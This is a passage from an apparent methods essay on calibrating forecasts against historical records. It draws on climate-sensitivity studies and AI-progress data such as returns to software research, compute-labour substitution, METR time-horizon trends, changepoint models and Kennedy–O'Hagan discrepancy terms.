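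The ocean data were useful because they ruled out a different region from the other two. If the deep ocean takes up heat quickly, the surface warms slowly even when sensitivity is high, so surface temperatures can't exclude that combination. The ocean data can, because the deep ocean would then have warmed more than it did.

| Property | Range searched | 90% range, flat priors | 90% range, expert prior on sensitivity |
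|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, °C | 0.5 to 10 | 1.4 to 7.7 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Aerosol forcing in the 1980s, W/m² | −1.5 to 0 | −0.95 to −0.30 | −0.88 to −0.26 |
| Ocean heat uptake, cm²/s | 0.2 to 64 | 1.8 to 56 | 1.3 to 56 |

Aerosol forcing was well constrained, and its range hardly depended on the prior for sensitivity. The upper limit on sensitivity depended heavily on that prior. Ocean heat uptake stayed almost as uncertain as before. The calculation used even steps in the square root of the uptake rate. A prior that is flat on that scale has a median of 17.8 cm²/s, and the posterior median was 17.6 cm²/s.

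A follow-up study greatly reduced the uncertainty in ocean heat uptake. In *Estimated PDFs of climate system properties including natural and anthropogenic forcings*, Forest, Stone and Sokolov (2006) added volcanic eruptions and changes in sunlight and land use to the simulations. The eruptions cooled the late twentieth century, so matching the observed warming required a higher sensitivity, slower ocean heat uptake or weaker aerosol cooling. The 90 percent range fell to 0.05–4.1 cm²/s for ocean heat uptake and rose to 2.1–8.9 °C for sensitivity.

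Most of the new range for ocean heat uptake lies below the old one. Part of the change came from revised ocean data with a 20 percent weaker warming trend, and part from comparing finer patterns of surface temperature. A parameter can therefore become tightly constrained without many more years of data, but the result then depends on whether the revised data and the choice of comparison are right.

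### The assumed history of aerosols

A parameter's range may be narrow because of an assumption about the inputs. Skeie and colleagues' main calibration used a published estimate of how aerosol cooling changed between 1750 and 2022. Each draw from the prior multiplied this whole history by one factor, which could make the cooling stronger or weaker but couldn't change its timing.

Calibrating on data up to 2019 gave an aerosol forcing for that year of −0.68 W/m² (90 percent range −1.1 to −0.28), compared with a prior mean of −1.1. The estimate is probably weaker than the prior mean because strong aerosol cooling between about 1970 and the 1990s would contradict the observed warming. The same factor applied to every year, so ruling out strong cooling in that period also ruled it out for 2019, even if recent observations alone would have allowed it.

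Skeie and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the assumed path of aerosol forcing. Changes before 1950 or after 2014 hardly affected the estimated sensitivity, while changes in between moved its upper limit by about 0.5 °C. In one test, they assumed that aerosol cooling strengthened steadily from 1950 to 2000 and then stayed constant. The estimated aerosol forcing for 2019 stayed close to its prior, the mean sensitivity rose from 2.1 to 2.5 °C, and the upper limit rose from 2.9 to 3.6 °C.

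They also used the data to help estimate how the aerosols' effect on clouds changed over time, by drawing separate factors for 1950 and 2014 and interpolating between them. With data up to 2022, this left the mean sensitivity about the same but raised its upper limit from 3.0 to 3.3 °C. A forecaster who is unsure about an input's history should likewise include free parameters for its shape as well as its overall size.

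There is also structural uncertainty, because feedbacks depend on which regions warm most, and this pattern will probably change. The record contains only feedbacks under the past pattern, so Skeie and colleagues conclude that it can't set an upper limit on the eventual warming. If they assume the change in pattern will weaken the Earth's heat loss by 0.5 W/m² per degree of warming, the mean sensitivity rises from 2.1 to 3 °C. If they assume 1 W/m², the top of the IPCC's range, it rises to 6.4 °C. Evidence about this change has to come from elsewhere, such as ancient climates.

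### Returns to software research

For AI forecasting, differences in the returns to research, *r*, matter most around 1, because if AI systems do all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, software progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below. Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software. The simple estimate in the table is the ratio of the two growth rates.

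| Field | Growth in efficiency | Simple estimate | Statistical estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–22 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90% range) |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–19 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90% range) |
| Solving logic problems (SAT solvers) | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90% range) |
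| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90% range) |
| Chess | 55% a year, 2013–24 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.15 (standard error) |

The first four fields have one observation of progress each, and the research input is the number of people who published papers on the subject. That choice matters a great deal because, in a young field, a count of specialists grows much faster than a count of everyone doing related work, which makes *r* look lower.

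The ranges are also narrower than the evidence justifies. Erdil and colleagues chose their priors so that technology would typically grow at the rate the simple estimate implies, which pulls the results towards that estimate. In chess, the only field with enough data to check the simple estimate, it was almost three times too high.

Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 depends on adjustments to the computer-vision figure that the historical record does not settle. Davidson and Houlden, who made the estimate, double the figure because more efficient training also produces more capable AI systems. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.

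Two of Davidson and Houlden's downward adjustments deal with causes that grew together. The computing power available for experiments rose along with the number of researchers, but it would stop growing in their scenario, so they lower their estimate to 3. Larger hardware also let researchers find methods that only work at larger scales. OpenAI estimates that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubles every 16 months instead of every 9, so Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16 and get 1.7. Finally, they make a deduction for returns that worsen as software approaches its limits, which gives the median of 1.2.

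Under the final range, the probability that *r* is above 1 is about 58 percent, so the data barely help answer the most important question, whether *r* is above 1 at all. A range this wide is reasonable because each adjustment is uncertain and nobody has observed AI research with a fixed amount of hardware.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get a value of about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using a broader measure of research effort that includes computing power. They take algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments each to grow about threefold a year. They don't know how much AI companies spend on each of the two inputs, which would normally determine how to weight them. But because both inputs grow at the same rate, the weights don't affect the growth of the total. For the same reason, the record contains almost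 no information about which input caused the progress.

The result is also sensitive to the efficiency figure. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the same growth in effort would give returns of 2.1.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

Even if AI systems supply abundant research labour, progress may still depend on how much computing power is available for experiments. Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress however much labour there is.

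A common formula for research effort, with compute *K*, labour *L* and a weight γ on compute, is:

effort = (γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies effort by about 330 if σ is 2.58, but by no more than 2 if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tested whether companies used more compute per employee when wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

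Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so each experiment needs more compute as those runs grow. They therefore added training compute to the regression, and σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

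Compute became much cheaper relative to labour while training runs grew enormously. These changes happened together, so it is hard to tell whether companies used more compute per employee because it was cheap or because their experiments had to be bigger.

Another problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. They point out that this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits so closely (R² of 0.98). Cunningham and colleagues quote a very different split, in which experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio changed over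 time.

The first estimate is less stable than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, while the original estimate is above it. The second estimate stays near or below zero in these checks.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute bottlenecks to future research. Forethought sets σ to 1. A forecaster would do better to give each specification a probability and run the forecast under both. Averaging the two estimates gives 1.24, which neither specification supports.

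### Remedies

Combining several kinds of observation works best when each leaves open different combinations of parameter values, as the ocean and surface data did for Forest and colleagues. For AI, this would mean adding measurements of algorithmic efficiency on fixed hardware to the record of overall progress. Adding more benchmarks that rise with the same growth in compute would do little, just as the upper-air temperatures ruled out many of the same parameter combinations as the surface temperatures.

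Pooling across fields with a hierarchical prior helps less, because the five software fields aren't very similar. If their central estimates were exact draws from one lognormal distribution, the 90 percent range for a sixth field would be about 0.4 to 5.4, wider than Forethought's range. Some of the differences between fields come from estimation error, so a full analysis might find more similarity. It would need more than one observation per field.

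Comparing companies at the same date removes the trends they share. One company may have many researchers and little compute while another has the reverse. But companies choose these amounts. One with better ideas may hire more researchers and buy more compute, so its faster progress wouldn't show the effect of either. Economists try to solve this with an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers, and the estimates of σ from the two specifications became 2.77 and 0.13. The instrument addresses the companies' choices, but the specifications still disagree. With four companies, most of the variation still comes from growth over time.

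Experiments can create variation that the historical record lacks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, and note that AI labour would make this cheaper. They also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling labour is probably too small a change for this purpose. Under the formula above with equal weights, it multiplies effort by 1.47 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.33 if σ is 0.5. Managers could hardly judge that difference. A tenfold increase in labour would multiply effort by 4.6 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.8 if σ is 0.5.

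Even a large change in compute can't determine σ on its own if the weight on compute is unknown. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If progress is proportional to effort and the weights are equal, the formula predicts a slowdown of 54 percent for σ = 2.58 and 82 percent for σ = 0.5. The researchers' estimate is closer to the first prediction, which assumes easy substitution, but σ = 0.5 also gives 40 percent if the weight on compute is 7 percent instead of 50. To separate σ from the weight, the interviewers would have to ask about at least one more amount of compute.

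## Records in which the process changes

The methods so far assumed that each parameter kept one value throughout the record and that every observation came from the same kind of test. Suppose instead that the time horizon doubled every seven months at first (1.7 doublings a year) and every four months later (3 doublings a year). How to handle the change depends on its cause. Companies may have expanded their computing power faster, which is a change in an input. The same growth in computing power may have started to produce more progress, which is a change in a parameter. Or the testers may have switched to tasks that suit newer AI systems, which is a change in the measuring instrument.

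### Changed inputs and changed instruments

A changed input is the easiest to handle. The forecaster puts the input's actual history into the forecasting model and leaves the parameters alone. Old observations then keep their full weight, provided the forecaster knows that history and the parameters stayed the same. A changed input can even help the forecaster distinguish between explanations that previously fit the record equally well. In the earlier example with effective compute, fast efficiency growth with low returns and slow efficiency growth with high returns both implied two doublings of the horizon a year. If growth in training compute had sped up from two doublings a year to three, the first combination would have implied 2.4 doublings of the horizon a year and the second 2.7, and the forecaster could have started to tell them apart from the record.

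When the instrument changes, the measurement equation needs a correction. The forecaster can estimate it from cases measured with both the old and new instruments, assuming that the same correction applies to the other cases. When METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, it remeasured 14 of its 33 AI systems. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A constant correction wouldn't work here, because the shift depends on how capable the system is. The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems hadn't changed.

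METR had no new measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old figures with new ones for later systems. GPT-4's horizon fell while those of its predecessors stayed the same, which makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but METR notes that the combined series is slightly less straight. Some of the bend in the record may therefore come from combining old and new measurements.

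### Changepoints and drifting parameters

If a parameter itself changed, the forecaster needs a model of how it changes. In a changepoint model, the parameter stays constant between sudden changes at unknown dates, and the prior specifies how frequent and how large the changes tend to be. If changes come once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in the 5.75 years of the invented record is 44 percent, and the chance of at least one in the next four years is 33 percent. A forecaster who accepts that growth changed in the past should include the chance that it will change again, rather than assume the latest growth rate will continue.

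The blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tests whether the time-horizon record has a changepoint. It compares one straight line with two joined segments using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and finds that the two segments score better. A commenter called this arbitrary and suggested starting from prior odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and multiplying them by the ratio of the two models' average likelihoods. The two methods are related, because half the difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of that ratio. A BIC advantage of 6 for the two segments would correspond to a ratio of about 20, which would turn those prior odds into 5 to 1 in favour of a change.

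The date of the change is less certain than its existence. The post refitted the segments many times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time. Half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but 5 percent fell at or before the start of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead finds a 40 percent acceleration in METR's record in October 2024. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, it finds a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. The date affects which explanations are possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent system trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, so it can't have caused a change in April.

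A parameter may also drift gradually. The usual model is a random walk:

growth rate this year = growth rate last year + shock

Here the horizon's growth rate drifts as a random walk, whereas in the section on unforced variability the horizon itself did, so the effect of each shock on the horizon grows every year. If a year's shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year, drift alone gives the forecast horizon a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings after one year and 2.3 after four. Drift suits a parameter that changes through many small influences, such as economic growth over the centuries. It handles sudden jumps badly, because the estimate takes several observations to catch up. As with slow fluctuations, the size of the shocks needs an informative prior.

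### How much of the past to use

A simpler approach is to drop old observations, which avoids bias from a period when growth was different but increases the variance of the estimate. The table is based on the invented record's 24 quarterly dates, with independent noise of 0.5 doublings and an assumed change in growth two years before the end. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. All figures are in doublings a year.

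| Data used | Standard error | Typical error if growth rose from 1.7 to 3 | Typical error if growth rose from 1.7 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Last 2 years | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Last 3 years | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Last 4 years | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Whole record | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

After a large change, the best window starts at the change. After a small one, it is better to include a year or two of data from before the change, and the whole record is better than the last two years alone. The standard error isn't a reliable guide to the best window, because it is smallest for the whole record, which is the worst choice after a large change.

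Discounting applies the same idea more gradually, by raising each observation's likelihood to a power that shrinks with age. With a half-life of one year, a quarterly observation from two years ago counts as a quarter of an observation, and even an endless record carries only as much weight as about six recent observations. Discounting assumes that old data lose relevance at a steady rate, which is roughly what happens when a parameter drifts. A changepoint model is better when relevance drops suddenly, and it also averages over possible dates for the change instead of assuming a single date.

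Picking the window after looking at the graph can bias the estimated growth rate. METR's new measurements give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Someone who starts the window in 2024 because growth looks fast from then on will tend to overestimate it, since a lucky run of releases can also make growth look fast.

### The pattern effect in climate

None of these methods helps if the change hasn't happened yet. Climate scientists face this problem with the pattern effect, the dependence of climate feedbacks on where the surface warms. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific warmed strongly, while parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean warmed little or cooled. Warming in the western Pacific heats the air high above the tropics, which helps low clouds persist over the cooler eastern waters. These clouds reflect sunlight, so the planet sheds extra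 heat easily. Scientists expect the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean to catch up eventually. The low clouds should then thin out, and each degree of warming will release less heat to space.

A climate model with constant feedbacks can therefore fit the historical record perfectly and still predict too little eventual warming. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly 4 watts per square metre (W/m²) of heating. If we estimate from the historical record that the Earth loses an extra 1.9 W/m² for each degree of warming, climate sensitivity is 4/1.9, or 2.1 °C. A correction that lowers this heat loss by 0.5 raises the sensitivity to 4/1.4, or 2.9 °C, and a correction of 1 raises it to 4/0.9, or 4.4 °C.

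For the second correction, the full calibration by Skeie and colleagues gave a mean of 6.4 °C, well above 4.4 °C, because the heat loss is uncertain and dividing by values near zero produces very high sensitivities. Using only recent data wouldn't remove the bias, because those data contain the same unrepresentative pattern, so the forecaster has to put a prior on the future change.

### Time horizons since 2024

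METR's full record from 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of about seven months, but the data since 2023 give about four. METR's range for the recent figure, 107 to 161 days, excludes seven months. However, METR calculated that range by resampling tasks and test runs, so it reflects measurement error but not the chance timing of discoveries and releases.

The difference between the two rates matters within a few years. An AI system's horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's older tasks could measure reliably, must double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, a working month. That takes about 14 months at the fast rate and 24 at the slow one. The table also includes two other possibilities and a working year of 2,000 hours.

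| What happens to growth | Months from 16 to 167 hours | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months continues | 14 | 28 |
| Every 4 months for another half-year, then every 7 | 19 | 44 |
| Every 7 months from now on | 24 | 49 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 12 | 21 |

In the last row, all future doublings together would take only 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. Timelines models are sensitive to the same choice. Daniel Kokotajlo writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that if growth is exponential and his other parameters stay the same, AI could do all of a leading project's coding in 2034 at the long-run rate, but in 2030 at the four-month rate.

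Single measurements are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But chance alone is unlikely to explain three years of faster growth. Under the random-walk noise used earlier, a growth rate estimated over three years has a standard error of 0.29 doublings a year. The rate since 2023 is 2.8 doublings a year, about three standard errors above the long-run rate of 1.9. If the noise were twice as large, the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which would be unremarkable.

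The scale of the test could also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, horizons crossed this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes), so steady improvement would have looked like an acceleration around the time of the supposed change. But horizons still doubled about every four months above this range, reaching 320 minutes by METR's estimate with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

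Other benchmarks partly confirm this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures but could not determine the new rate. Those three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The post *General capability and capabilities generally* warns that a shared flaw in measurement may cause two indices to speed up together.

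The faster growth in time horizons may be temporary. From 2024, companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Kokotajlo argues that they can't keep scaling it this fast once it takes most of their training compute, so growth in horizons should fall back towards its long-run average. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and expects the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. This explanation attributes the change to an input, so a forecaster with data on reinforcement learning compute could include that data in the model instead of a changepoint.

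Perhaps training AI systems to reason permanently increased the productivity of each unit of further investment. Epoch AI's best-performing description of the data is consistent with this. It uses separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, and the reasoning line is two to three times as steep. But a temporary boost would look the same until it ended.

**Superexponential growth.** An AI system that outperforms humans on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such systems ever exist, the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. Kokotajlo finds this plausible but doubts that it explains the recent speed-up, because progress on other benchmarks also sped up, and nobody expects those to go to infinity. Growth could also accelerate because AI systems speed up AI research, which would affect all benchmarks.

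### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence is the growth rate over the next year or two, but one measurement would only weakly distinguish fast growth from slow. After a year, a horizon that doubles every four months is 1.3 doublings ahead of one that doubles every seven. If the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 95 percent interval, the measurement error has a standard deviation of almost one doubling. A result exactly on the fast line would therefore favour the faster rate by only 2.5 to 1. Halving the error would raise this to about 39 to 1, and so would waiting a second year. Steady fast growth is even harder to distinguish from accelerating growth, because the horizon in the table's last row doubles 3.4 times in the first year instead of 3.

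So far, data from 2026 give little sign of a return to the slow rate. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on the company's own research tasks. In March they succeeded on 23 percent of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and in October on 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless the mix of tasks became easier.

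Results at higher reliability are less impressive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected Anthropic's Claude Mythos to have a horizon of about 6 hours at 80 percent success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that METR's figure is 4 hours, and that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought growth in the 80 percent horizon had already returned to its earlier rate after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. If reliability keeps lagging, growth in the 50 percent horizon will overstate progress towards AI systems that people can leave unsupervised.

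The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, though Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number.

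A one-off jump can look like a change in slope if only one or two observations follow it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz considers a single jump at Mythos a defensible reading of Anthropic's public systems. But he argues that the unreleased systems in METR's data rule out a single jump because they continue along the steeper line.

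The comparison also depends on the earlier period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Their finding doesn't contradict METR's, because spending can grow faster without training compute doing so, but it leaves less of the speed-up to attribute to AI. Data on every major input, for several companies, would do more than another benchmark to show how much AI contributed.

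Until then, the forecaster should again run the forecast under each explanation and weight the results by probability. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and raised the median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By February 2026, METR's estimate had already reached about 12 hours.

### If compute growth slows

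A slowdown in computing power would change an input in a way that the record has never contained. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how it would affect the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that the compute used for experiments drives improvements in algorithms. Their main model excludes research labour, which rules out by assumption an explosion of progress driven by AI researchers alone.

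Their algorithm equation is the one that Erdil and colleagues estimated for software, with experiment compute as the research input. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times the same rate. If training and experiments also take constant shares of total compute, the result is:

growth of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Here ε is the number of doublings of the horizon per doubling of effective compute. Horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that ε is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

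To test whether ε is constant, they compared differently sized versions of two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within each family are the same, so only compute varies. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained 91 percent of the variation in horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each system used its compute. The slope was about 0.45. This evidence is useful because it separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms, which the historical record can't do. But it is limited, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the line flattens somewhat for the largest systems.

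The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The second delay is longer because the 80 percent horizon is further behind, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

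When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. That calculation assumes the number of researchers keeps growing at its past rate, and it leaves out research done by AI systems. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI labour already contributes a good deal, and the model probably overstates how much a compute slowdown would matter.

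The derivation also requires a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizon growth sped up in 2024 and 2025 but compute growth did not. If so, the ratio changed, and progress may depend less on compute than the formula implies.

The slowdown would also matter less at the faster rate. If the 50 percent horizon was about 16 hours in May 2026, when METR reached the limit of its older tasks, doubling every four months would take it to a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The 80 percent horizon, starting from 4 hours, would need 5.4 doublings and reach a working month in early 2028. At seven months per doubling, the 80 percent horizon would take until mid-2029 even without a slowdown, and compute would be growing more slowly for most of the last year and a half.

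## Forecasting models with the wrong form

The forecast for a compute slowdown used equations that leave out research done by AI systems. If that research matters, no parameter values make the equations right. Calibration still produces a posterior, because Bayes' rule only compares parameter values with each other. As the record grows, the posterior concentrates on the values that best compensate for the missing research.

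### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this problem with an invented machine that turns effort *x* into work. The model of the machine assumes that work is proportional to effort:

work = β × *x*

The true efficiency β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share of the effort, so the machine really follows a curve:

work = 0.65 × *x* / (1 + 0.05 × *x*)

β still has a physical meaning, as the efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the straight line to noisy observations. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

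| Observations | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations below the true value. More data make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. The value it converges to depends on which efforts the experimenter observed, much as an estimated growth rate depends on which years a record covers.

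The wrong form also makes predictions inaccurate. The line fitted to 91 efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts 3.43 units of work at an effort of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.07 from the uncertainty in β, but the machine does 3.00.

O'Hagan's other example is closer to forecasting. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model assumes exponential cooling, which is slightly wrong. After calibration on 91 observations from before time 1, the model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6 at time 5.0 ± 0.5, but the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2.

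### Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 framework adds an unknown curve, δ, for the mismatch between the model and reality. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, restate it as:

observation at *x* = ρ × model output at *x* with parameters θ + δ(*x*) + measurement error

Here *x* stands for the known conditions, such as the effort or the date, and ρ is a scale factor that many analysts set to 1. The prior for δ is a Gaussian process, the same tool that emulators use. It typically has a mean of zero and a covariance such as:

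covariance of δ(*x*) and δ(*x*′) = σ² × exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / (2ℓ²))

The mean is zero because the direction of the error is unknown. σ is the error's likely size, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the error changes. If ℓ is two years, the correlation between errors is 0.88 when they are one year apart, 0.61 at two years, and 0.01 at six.

These covariances add to the matrix Σ in the likelihood, so a discrepancy looks much like slow unforced variability. But if someone could rerun history, the unforced variability would change and the discrepancy would stay the same.

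Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term to the model of the machine. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, became accurate and improved with more observations. The posterior for β became much wider and stopped getting worse with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022) report in *Physical Parameter Calibration* that the average estimate of β was 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from the true value than the estimate without a discrepancy term.

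Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then used what an engineer would know about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. These constraints specify the direction of the error but not its size.

Extrapolation remained difficult. At an effort of 6, the unconstrained version gave a wide range that more data didn't narrow, because all the data came from efforts below 4. At the true β, the discrepancy is −0.43 at an effort of 4 and −0.90 at 6, so it more than doubles just outside the data. A Gaussian process with a mean of zero instead returns to zero far from the data, which leaves the model uncorrected. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which is harder to get than knowledge of it within that range.

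A forecast from a historical record always extrapolates in time. A discrepancy curve fitted to the past can remove bias from the estimate of today's level, but it has no effect on the central forecast beyond a few length scales into the future.

### Why parameters and discrepancy are confounded

For any parameter value, some discrepancy curve makes the model fit the record perfectly, so only the priors can determine how much of the observed growth to attribute to the parameter and how much to the discrepancy. Suppose a forecaster's prior for a growth parameter has a mean of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the discrepancy's effect on the growth rate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An infinitely long record shows that growth was exactly 2.5 doublings a year. The parameter's posterior mean is then 2.46, because its prior variance is 92 percent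 of the sum of the two prior variances. Its posterior standard deviation is 0.29, even with unlimited data.

Tuo and Wu proved that in a simplified, noise-free version of the framework, the estimate converges to a value that depends on the chosen covariance formula. The formula penalises oscillation in the discrepancy more than its size. One of their examples compares three computer models. Two have large, smooth errors, typically around 3.2, and the third has a small, wavy error of about 0.7. The method selects one of the first two, even when it can estimate the length scale from the data. With a noise term, some of the wavy error could be attributed to noise, so the preference might be weaker in practice. It is still unfortunate for forecasting, because a large, slowly changing error damages a long-range forecast more than a small oscillation around the right path does.

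Tuo and Wu's solution is to define the best parameter value as the one that minimises the average squared distance between the model and reality. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, builds this definition into the prior for the discrepancy. Writing *f* for the model's output, he requires:

∫ δ(*x*) × ∂*f*(*x*, θ)/∂θ d*x* = 0

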